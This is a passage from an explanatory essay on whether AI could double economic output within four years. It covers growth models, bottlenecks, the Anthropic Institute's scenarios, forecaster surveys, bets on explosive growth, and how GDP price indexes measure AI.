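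The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that it stops applying once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti agree, and growth explodes in their model when that happens, so the disagreement is about when machines will get there. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to their work, reports that the fastest scenario in a newer version of that work reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because general-purpose robots should match human workers by about 2030 instead of in the 2040s or later. Some tasks will still be scarce after that, but mostly things like energy supply, which more machines can increase.

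Automation may not need to be complete. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the wider economy. How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters more than whether a few are left in any given year.

Estimates also differ on how far the economy could grow if some tasks still required people. According to Jones and Tonetti, if people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. Income per person would eventually grow by only 0.5% a year, doubling every 140 years. Binder thinks production could grow 20-fold before the same 5% became a limit, because workers from the other tasks could move into the remaining ones. The 3.6-fold figure leaves out that movement, which would take time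 because so many people would need retraining. Even a 3.6-fold increase is nearly two doublings. If it took seven years, output would grow by about 20% a year and double within four years, but growth would then fade without output ever doubling within one year.

Bottlenecks could also make a takeoff more abrupt. If a handful of tasks hold growth near 3% until one new kind of robot can do all of them, the economy skips the gradual acceleration that would otherwise have come first. The faster simulation, by contrast, has an intermediate phase because AI removes the bottlenecks one at a time over decades.

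### What could still slow growth after full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that once AI can do all the thinking, the supply of computers and robots would limit output, which would grow at the same rate as capital. The doubling time would again depend on s, v and δ.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth. They take regulation seriously, but doubt that it could hold growth down for long, because governments would have to coordinate worldwide and control many separate developers while the cost of training AI kept falling. Binder adds that an automated industry could move to whichever country allowed it. These are reasons to doubt that regulation could prevent rapid growth permanently. Yudkowsky's argument could still hold, because it requires only a delay that lasts until decisive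 AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu find the objection about physical limits weak because its supporters rarely calculate how much growth land or energy would allow. They also doubt that people's preference for human-made goods would hold back the whole economy. Adding a delay of a few years between investment and a working AI system lowers their predicted growth rate only slightly. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn that no one has tested growth models under such conditions.

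*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes several of these obstacles in one simulation. Investment buys computing power and better software, which let AI take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for further investment. Slow-growing sectors, limited energy and the cost of changing investment quickly hold this process back. *GATE* has no single growth path because users can change its assumptions. Its gradual automation makes an intermediate phase more likely than in a model where AI replaces all workers at once, but assuming rapid progress and weak bottlenecks can shorten that phase.

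## What current scenarios and forecasts imply

Output doubles in four years if it grows by an average of 18.9% a year, or 17.3% if growth compounds continuously. Few forecasts published in 2025 and 2026 are that high. Most cover only the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, while Christiano's criterion applies to world output.

### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

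*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts or taking patients' medical histories. AI can take over a task completely or make a worker more productive at it. The model applies AI only to cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. In the model, AI affects other workers, such as electricians and cleaners, only indirectly.

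The effect on productivity depends mainly on three numbers. The first, m, is the share of all human work that AI is able to do or help with. The second, d, is the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI. The third, a, is the productivity gain on each piece of work done with AI, measured as a logarithm. Workers receive about 60% of national income, so the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, is roughly

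0.6 × m × d × a.

For example, suppose AI can affect 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that, and it makes them 57% more productive (a = 0.45). AI is then involved in 12% of all work, and total factor productivity rises by about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because AI makes capital more profitable and investors build more of it. The extra capital accounts for more than half of the GDP gain.

In the new model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, compared with 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. Scarce physical work is therefore a bottleneck in both, but a milder one in the new model. The new model also includes unemployment. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs may have to change occupation, and the economy loses their output while they search.

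### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. All three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and hardly differ until after 2027.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
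| Productivity gain where people use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP compared with 2024 | +12.7% | +14.5% | +22.1% | +49.3% |
| Growth over the previous year (continuous rate) | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 35 years | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

Even the extreme scenario falls slightly short of a four-year doubling. Growth reaches a continuous rate of 15.4%, equivalent to 16.6% a year, only at the end of the scenario. Output rises by about 43% over the four years to the start of 2030, and would rise by 85% over the following four years if growth stayed at 15.4%.

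World output would grow much more slowly than US output. If the United States followed the extreme scenario while the rest of the world kept growing at 3% a year, the world economy would be growing at about 7% by 2030, a doubling time of about ten years. A four-year doubling of world output would require other large economies to accelerate too.

The extreme scenario might still lead to a four-year doubling in the United States after 2030. If its trends in AI's abilities, use and productivity continued and displaced workers found new jobs immediately, the model's equations imply that growth would peak at about 25% in 2030. Output would more than double between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033. Growth would fall to about 12% by 2033 as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over, so there would be no one-year doubling. This is a rough extension of the model. Korinek and colleagues stop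 at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could matter a great deal by then.

The scenarios are intended for comparing assumptions and have no probabilities attached. They leave out business cycles, financial crises and catastrophes. The results are sensitive to how readily investors supply capital. Even the extreme scenario would not double output by 2030. Its gain in GDP ranges from 21%, if capital is slow to respond, to 43%, if investors supply as much as the economy wants at today's rate of return.

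In the model, AI also has only a small effect on research. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so it grows when AI makes the economy larger, but new ideas don't help AI take over more tasks. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, and note that the model cannot produce the research-driven explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe.

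But the scenarios' assumptions about what AI will be able to do partly account for faster AI research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to a general audience, explains that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Some of the outside economists who commented on a draft of the paper thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

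A survey in August 2026 asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030, how widely it would be used and how much time it would save. Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, close to the substantial scenario, with a doubling time of 13 years. A quarter of respondents gave answers that implied growth of about 10% or more, with a doubling time of 7 years or less. These figures depend on the model as well as on respondents' expectations about AI, because respondents did not forecast growth themselves.

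### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed people about economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

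Respondents gave overall forecasts, then forecasts for each of three scenarios of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in days or months, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

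| Median forecast of annual US growth | Overall, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–49 | Doubling time at the 2045–49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 16 years |

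Growth of 2.5% doubles output in 28 years and is slightly higher than most official and private forecasts, which are closer to 2%. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects a doubling time of about 20 years, which would not be unusual by historical standards. The AI experts expect faster growth, but the typical expert gave only a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 9.3%, a rate that doubles output in nearly eight years. A few experts predicted growth well above 10%.

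*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists economists' reasons for expecting so little change, including the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the effects of an ageing population and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Others thought rapid AI progress could cause social collapse or war, which would reduce output.

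These forecasts are limited evidence against a four-year doubling because they cover only 2025–29 and 2045–49. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, and much of the first period comes before the most capable systems exist. The survey did not ask about the years between the two periods, and an economy could grow at 20% a year for part of the 2030s and be back at 3.5% by 2045–49. The institute calculates that growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050, but that assumes steady growth.

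The low response rate is another limitation. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, about 3%, completed the survey. They adjusted the economists' results to match the experience and location of those they had invited. This made little difference, but the adjustment can't correct for unusual opinions among those who took part.

Karger and colleagues found in their survey that differences over the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the disagreement about long-run growth than differences over how capable AI will become, contrary to what the economist Tom Cunningham had argued. The contrast with the Anthropic Institute's model fits this finding. The model's substantial scenario has much less capable AI than the survey's rapid scenario, yet growth reaches 5.4% by 2030.

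### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. The lowest listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. If the economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year, that would shorten its doubling time from 35 years to just under 34. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth after widespread adoption, which would cut the doubling time to about 20 years.

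Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth reaches about 18% a year, so output doubles in slightly more than four years. If full automation takes five years instead, output doubles every four years. With its default settings, *GATE* predicts that world output will be growing 30% a year by 2035. But Ege Erdil, who led the work on *GATE*, does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

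Of the predictions from people close to the AI industry, Amodei's falls short of a four-year doubling, while Aschenbrenner's and Douglas's exceed it.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median forecast, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists' median with rapid AI progress, 2045–49 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Moll and Imas's suggested baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
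| Anthropic Institute, substantial scenario | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme scenario | 16.6% | 4.5 years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| *GATE* with default settings, by 2035 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Douglas | 100% | 1 year |

Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are improving explosively. But they consider 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and think double-digit growth would need five conditions to hold together:

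- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates, instead of on things that need human contact or scarce materials.
- Firms invest, and somebody can afford to buy what they produce.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

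If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five hold. The chance is probably higher because the conditions probably aren't independent. For example, AI that could automate most jobs would be more likely to automate research too.

Some of the five conditions are also probably unnecessary for reaching double-digit growth. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches it without robots and with almost no boost from research. Moll and Imas cite the Institute's model in support of their view because only one of its three scenarios reaches such fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces growth above 30% without any acceleration in research, if AI workers are cheap enough. The conditions make more sense as requirements for sustaining double-digit growth. When the extreme scenario is extended past 2030, growth fades within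 a few years because AI takes over only cognitive work.

Moll and Imas suggest that people may expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Programmers at an AI company, for instance, see AI transform their work long before it changes how hospitals or building sites operate. This explains how insiders could be wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are. The argument against double-digit growth depends on whether the conditions hold.

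### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet money on slow growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession isn't enough.

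The participants will count only humans when calculating output per person, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. They adjust the stakes for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if fast growth has a 20% chance. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Winning money may matter less to people who have just become much richer or are living through a dangerous upheaval, so someone who thought fast growth had a 25% chance might still decline to bet on it.

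MacAskill's side could win the bet without output doubling in four years. The bet requires only one year of 15% growth in output per person, a rate that would take five years to double it. In the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win in early 2030 if the population grew as fast as the labour force.

An earlier bet at the same odds is closer to the usual definition of explosive growth. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes Matthew Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in some year before 2043. The stakes are shares in a stock-market fund, initially worth $4,000 and $1,000, so the prize would grow if AI made companies much more valuable. A single year of 30% growth would not necessarily mean that output doubled in four years. If output grew 5% in each of the other three years, the total increase would be only about 50%.

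### Growth in 2026 and the AI investment boom

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, output would double in 16 or 17 years. But quarterly figures are volatile and subject to revision. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives a first estimate of 3.4% for the same quarter, and growth of 2.2% in the second quarter and only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters together, output grew by about 2.2%, which implies a doubling time of 32 years. This growth was slower than the average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026).

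AI has contributed to this growth mainly through spending on data centres, computers and software. The size of the contribution depends on how one treats imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. If an American company spends $1 million on servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so US GDP stays the same.

James Knightley, writing for the bank ING, calculates that investment in data centres, software and information-processing equipment accounted for about half of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that three economists at the Federal Reserve estimated a smaller net contribution from AI-related investment, about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, or roughly a third. The contribution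 would have been larger if companies had imported less of the equipment.

In the third quarter, imports may have cancelled most of the direct gain. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly uses local labour. Servers made abroad also count towards the output of the countries that make them, so the whole investment counts towards world output.

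For US output to double in four years, it would have to grow by 18.9% a year. Even on the Federal Reserve economists' estimate, AI would have to contribute about 24 times as much as it did in the first quarter to reach that rate, if the rest of the economy continued to add about 1.4 percentage points. Investment figures measure companies' spending on AI, which can rise long before AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. A boom in data centres could be followed by a large productivity gain or by none.

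## What real GDP records when some prices collapse

If AI makes some goods very cheap but barely changes the prices of others, the quantities people buy will grow at very different rates. Real GDP combines these quantities into one number, and whether it doubles in four years depends partly on how statisticians combine them and partly on what people choose to buy.

### Turning spending into real output

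To compare two years, statisticians value both years' quantities at the same prices. A Laspeyres index uses prices from the first year, and a Paasche index uses prices from the second:

Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

Here p is a price, q is a quantity, 0 and 1 mark the two years, and Σ means the sum over all goods. People usually buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. The Laspeyres index values the extra units at the old, high price, so it shows a large rise in output. The Paasche index values them at the new, low price, so it shows a smaller rise. The Fisher index is a compromise between the two, the square root of their product.

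Prices from decades ago are a poor guide to what goods are worth now. The BEA therefore calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the results, which economists call chaining. If output grows 3% one year and 4% the next, the chained index rises 7.1% over the two years (1.03 × 1.04 ≈ 1.071).

When changes are small, all three indexes give nearly the same answer, which is the average growth of the quantities weighted by spending:

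g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where s is each good's share of spending and g is its growth rate. If a product accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real output.

### A price fall in half the economy

Suppose people spend $1 on goods that AI will make cheaper and $1 on everything else, and one unit of each costs $1. The price of the first group then falls to 10 cents. People still have $2 to spend, because workers who no longer make the cheaper goods earn the same amount making other things.

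If people want the two kinds of goods in fixed proportions, $2 now buys 1.82 units of each, so real output rises 1.8-fold. If the price falls 10,000-fold instead, $2 buys just under two units of each. The other goods still cost $1 each, so output can never double, however cheap the AI goods become.

If people keep spending half their money on AI goods and half on the rest, a tenfold fall in the price of AI goods lets them buy ten units of AI goods and one unit of the rest. The Laspeyres index rises to 5.5, the Paasche index to 1.8 and the Fisher index to 3.2. After a 10,000-fold fall, the Fisher index is 100.

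These are two cases in a range measured by the elasticity of substitution. The figures below use the CES function again, this time to model consumer preferences.

| Elasticity of substitution | Real output after a tenfold price fall | Real output after a 10,000-fold fall | Share of spending on AI goods after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 3.9-fold | 24% |
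| 1 (constant spending shares) | 3.2-fold | 100-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5-fold | 5,000-fold | 91% |

So whether the same technology meets a doubling threshold can depend on demand. If the tenfold fall takes four years, constant spending shares give a doubling time of 2.4 years, while fixed proportions leave output just short of doubling over that period. In the second case, ordinary growth of 3% a year in everything else would take output past double.

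The choice of index also matters if prices fall suddenly. The United States chains Fisher indexes, while many European countries chain Laspeyres indexes. With constant spending shares, a tenfold price fall within a single year would raise measured output 5.5-fold under the Laspeyres method and 3.2-fold under the Fisher method. If the same fall were spread over ten years, the increases would be 3.4-fold and 3.2-fold.

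### Shrinking weights

If the price of the AI goods now falls tenfold every year for four years, output more than triples each year with constant spending shares. With fixed proportions, it grows by 82% in the first year, 9% in the second, 0.9% in the third and 0.1% in the fourth. The technology improves at the same pace throughout, but with fixed proportions the AI goods' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, then to 1%, so they soon add almost nothing to output growth.

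This is Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians to perform as when it was written. As other work becomes more productive, wages rise everywhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. Spending shifts towards the activities that improve most slowly, and these activities increasingly determine overall growth. The production bottlenecks described earlier work in much the same way, through tasks instead of goods.

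Past technologies suggest that a good's share of GDP can move in either direction. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy* that computer chips kept a modest but fairly stable share of GDP through decades of collapsing prices, which is close to the case of constant shares. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) cites evidence that several important categories of goods first gained a larger share of GDP as they became more abundant, then lost it once people had nearly as much as they wanted. AI services could follow that pattern, with real output growing explosively for a few years and then more slowly.

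### When the order of events matters

Chained figures can also depend on the route an economy takes. Trammell shows that this dependence disappears if everyone has the same tastes and would buy goods in the same proportions at any level of income. Both cases in the two-good example meet these conditions, but real people don't, since the poor spend a much larger share of their income on food than the rich do.

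In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of food and entertainment and ends with 100 units of food and nine of entertainment. People value each extra unit of food less than the last, but value every extra unit of entertainment equally. (Their utility is ln *f* + *e*, where *f* is food and *e* is entertainment.) At the start, they spend half their money on each.

If food becomes abundant first, its 100-fold growth has a weight of one half, so it multiplies real output by 10. The later growth in entertainment multiplies output by 5, for a total increase of 50-fold. If entertainment grows first, output rises 5-fold, but food's share of spending falls to a tenth. The 100-fold growth in food then multiplies output by only 1.6, for a total increase of about 8-fold.

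The two economies have identical quantities of everything at the start, and again at the end. If the change takes 12 years, output doubles every 2.1 years on average in the first economy and every four years in the second.

Valuing everything at the prices of a fixed year would remove this dependence on the route but create a worse problem. In a comment on an earlier post by Trammell, Jess Riedel noted that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, while manufacturers now make almost a sextillion a year. At 1949 prices, those transistors alone would be worth roughly a trillion trillion dollars, billions of times current world output. Trammell's own example is an ocean that turns into orange juice. At last year's prices, output would rise enormously, though nobody's life would change much.

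### Better goods and the price of light

So far the goods have stayed the same while their prices fell. In practice products also improve, and a price index that misses the improvement records too little growth. In the best-known demonstration, a study of lighting published in the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself, in cents per thousand lumen-hours, instead of the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. The price of light fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to about a tenth of a cent in 1992, while a conventional index of lighting prices would have risen three- to fivefold. The conventional method therefore made the 1992 price, relative to 1800, around a thousand times too high, an error of 3.6% a year.

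Few products have improved as much as lighting, so economists can't apply that figure to the whole economy. DeLong nevertheless used Nordhaus's work to justify the extra quadrupling of output in his preferred series. With this correction, world output grew about 230-fold between 1800 and 2000, doubling every 25 years on average. Without it, output grew about 60-fold, doubling every 34 years. Since the correction starts in 1800, it also makes the acceleration around the industrial revolution look sharper.

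A chained index also misses what buyers gain when an entirely new product first appears, because it includes the product only from its second period on the market, when there is an earlier price to compare. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. Researchers can help measure such gains by asking people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up a product, including free ones such as search engines.

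### New goods that slow measured growth

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell argues that new goods would distort measured growth even if statisticians valued them perfectly. In his example, an economy makes one good and produces 2% more of it each year. Machines then take over all production and make a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity grows by 30% a year for both goods, and people spend all their extra income on the new one. After that, productivity grows by 100% a year for the old good but stops improving for the new one.

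By then the old good accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending, so real GDP grows by 1.5% a year, more slowly than before automation. Without the new good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but people would be much worse off. Output doubles every 2.3 years during the 14-year boom with or without the new good, but only the economy without it later doubles its output within a year.

Trammell distinguishes this from Baumol's effect, which concerns goods that already exist. Here, fast growth isn't guaranteed even if machines take over every existing job, because people can move their spending to something new. Riedel thought this was still essentially Baumol's effect, and that the result came from the assumptions about people's tastes. On Riedel's view, AI is no more likely than earlier technologies to reveal a sudden change in what people want, and real GDP should grow quickly as long as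 some people have ambitions that more resources can always help them pursue.

That is a fair objection to treating the example as a forecast, but the mechanism could repeat. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. By then people have switched to newer goods that are still scarce, so real GDP grows at a constant rate forever. Horii (2025) reaches a similar result in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*. If a constant number of new goods arrives each year and each goes through a typical product life cycle, measured GDP can grow steadily without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. Steady growth in measured GDP is therefore weak evidence that technology is advancing steadily.

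New goods may also grow slowly, because each product improves less quickly when a fixed number of researchers divide their time among more products. Trammell supposes that productivity grows by 5% a year with one good, 2.5% with two and 5/n% with n. Under this assumption, inventing more goods always makes people better off and lowers GDP growth.

Trammell still considers explosive growth plausible once machines can do everything, but gives a very wide range for its peak rate, with a roughly 50% chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. Even at ten times the present rate, output would take more than a year to double.

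### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI is an extreme case for a price index because its quality changes so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less.

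The pace varies by task and over time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The cost of matching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

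By contrast, a price index for the whole market fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) bases this index on 21,024 posted prices for AI models that write text and code. It is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model from month to month. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index cannot measure that improvement.

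Zhu then used a hedonic index, which measures price changes at constant quality by estimating how prices depend on quality. The index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months when cheap, capable new models appeared, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

The 40% and 13-fold figures measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that can do a particular job, while Zhu averages prices across all models on sale. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets roughly the larger saving, but many buyers don't switch. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had too little data to tell whether it had fallen.

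The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Converting that revenue into real output with each measure of price shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure of price | Change in price per year | Implied growth in real AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices of existing models (Zhu) | −7% | 5-fold |
| Posted prices at constant capability (Zhu) | −40% | 8-fold |
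| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% | 61-fold |
| Cheapest model at each level of performance (Korinek and McKelvey) | −94% | 75-fold |

At present these differences barely affect GDP, because AI is a small part of spending. If final users accounted for all of the nearly $200 billion spent on generative AI each year, a 13-fold fall in its price would add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth. For the United States, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the gains in AI quality would have added at most 2 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, and that much only if they had passed fully into final goods. No one knows how much economic value a higher benchmark score adds.

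The choice of price index would matter far more if AI took up 7% of final spending and kept that share. A 13-fold annual price fall would then contribute about 18 percentage points to growth, enough by itself to double output in four years. With the matched-model index, the same spending would contribute half a point.

### How official statistics price AI

Official methods are closer to the matched-model end. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the consumer price index, follows the prices of identical software products and makes no explicit adjustment for quality. This worked tolerably well for ordinary software, because sellers discounted old versions when better ones came out, and the index recorded those discounts. It works less well for subscriptions that sellers update continuously. If a spreadsheet program gains an AI assistant and its price rises by 20%, the index counts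 the whole increase as inflation.

Something like this may have happened recently. To calculate real consumer spending, the BEA was using the consumer price index for software and accessories, which rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026 after falling by about 5% a year for decades. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found that part of the rise came from flash drives, which the index covers but the BEA's spending category does not. Leaving them out lowers the figure to 52%. Leading AI models also improved by an average of 39% on benchmarks over those four months. If a quarter of that gain reached consumer software, the increase would be 22%, and if half did, it would be 1%.

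The BEA has since announced a different method. From 30 September 2026 it would combine the consumer index with producer prices for data processing and video games, according to *美国要改“统计方法”了！* (龙, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site. The bank UBS complained, according to the same report, that the BEA had mostly chosen to revise categories that were pushing inflation up, and had not published enough detail for outsiders to check the results. None of the three price series in the new method measures AI capability.

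Companies sell much of their AI to other businesses rather than final users. If a law firm uses AI to review contracts, the gain appears in real GDP only when the firm charges less for the same service or sells more of it, and statisticians record the change. When a company builds its own AI system, statisticians often value the system at its production cost. Brookings gives the example of a model whose usefulness doubles through fine-tuning or better tools while its recorded cost stays flat, so none of the improvement appears in real output.

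Economists have had similar worries about computers and the internet. Several investigated whether unmeasured digital goods could explain the slow productivity growth of recent decades, and concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain it. Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion, and don't think the errors from AI are large enough to change headline GDP much today. They expect the errors to grow if AI begins to replace workers instead of helping them, because people's limited time and attention would no longer cap AI's effect on output.

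### The case for real GDP

Despite these problems, real GDP has an advantage over simpler measures because it weights growth by spending, which gives the most weight to the things buyers would pay most to have more of. People choosing between AI and haircuts spend each extra dollar on whichever is worth more to them, until the last dollar spent on each brings roughly the same benefit. Relative prices therefore show roughly how much buyers value a little more of each good.

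Counts of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process, have no such weighting. A model that uses twice as many tokens to reach the same answer has doubled its output by this measure. Korinek and McKelvey had to adjust for this because models' answers to benchmark questions were getting about 2.2 times longer every year. A count of completed tasks gives summarizing an email the same weight as designing a new drug.

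The same reasoning defends the small gain in the fixed-proportions example, where the price of AI goods has already fallen tenfold and another thousandfold fall raises real output by only 10%. The technical advance is enormous, but buyers in that economy have little use for more AI goods unless they can also have more of everything else. Riedel's comment describes GDP as a measure of how fast the world is getting what it wants, and recommends measuring other things of interest, such as energy use, directly.

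The defence applies only to things people buy, and only to the value of buying slightly more of them. A free AI tutor may transform someone's education while adding nothing to consumer spending. A new capability can matter greatly to an army or a research laboratory long before it makes up a noticeable share of anyone's purchases. When output fails to double, the total alone can't show whether AI has changed little or has produced an abundance of things people no longer spend much on. Statisticians can usually distinguish the two cases using the prices and quantities of individual goods, which they already collect.

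## Measuring output when human labour is no longer central

Even with a perfect price index, statisticians would still have to decide what belongs in total output. As Korinek and McKelvey point out, statisticians designed the national accounts for an economy organised around people. If machines came to do most of the producing, investing and perhaps buying, GDP could still double in four years, but we would learn less from that about how people live.

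### Work inside firms and at home

Suppose a law firm sells $1 million of services a year and pays its lawyers $800,000. It replaces half of them with AI that costs $100,000, and keeps its prices and caseload the same. GDP doesn't change, because clients still buy $1 million of legal services. The AI company's value added comes out of the law firm's. The total is the same whether the law firm rents the AI or runs its own.

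Whether computing power adds directly to GDP depends on what it is used for. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, list several ways it can do so. A consumer can buy a chatbot subscription, a government department can run a model on a rented cloud, or a foreign company can use an American data centre. An AI company can also train a new model, which counts as research and therefore as investment. But a car manufacturer that uses the same computers to run its production line is buying an intermediate input. So $1 million of computing adds $1 million to GDP if a company records it as research, but nothing directly if the company records it as a running cost.

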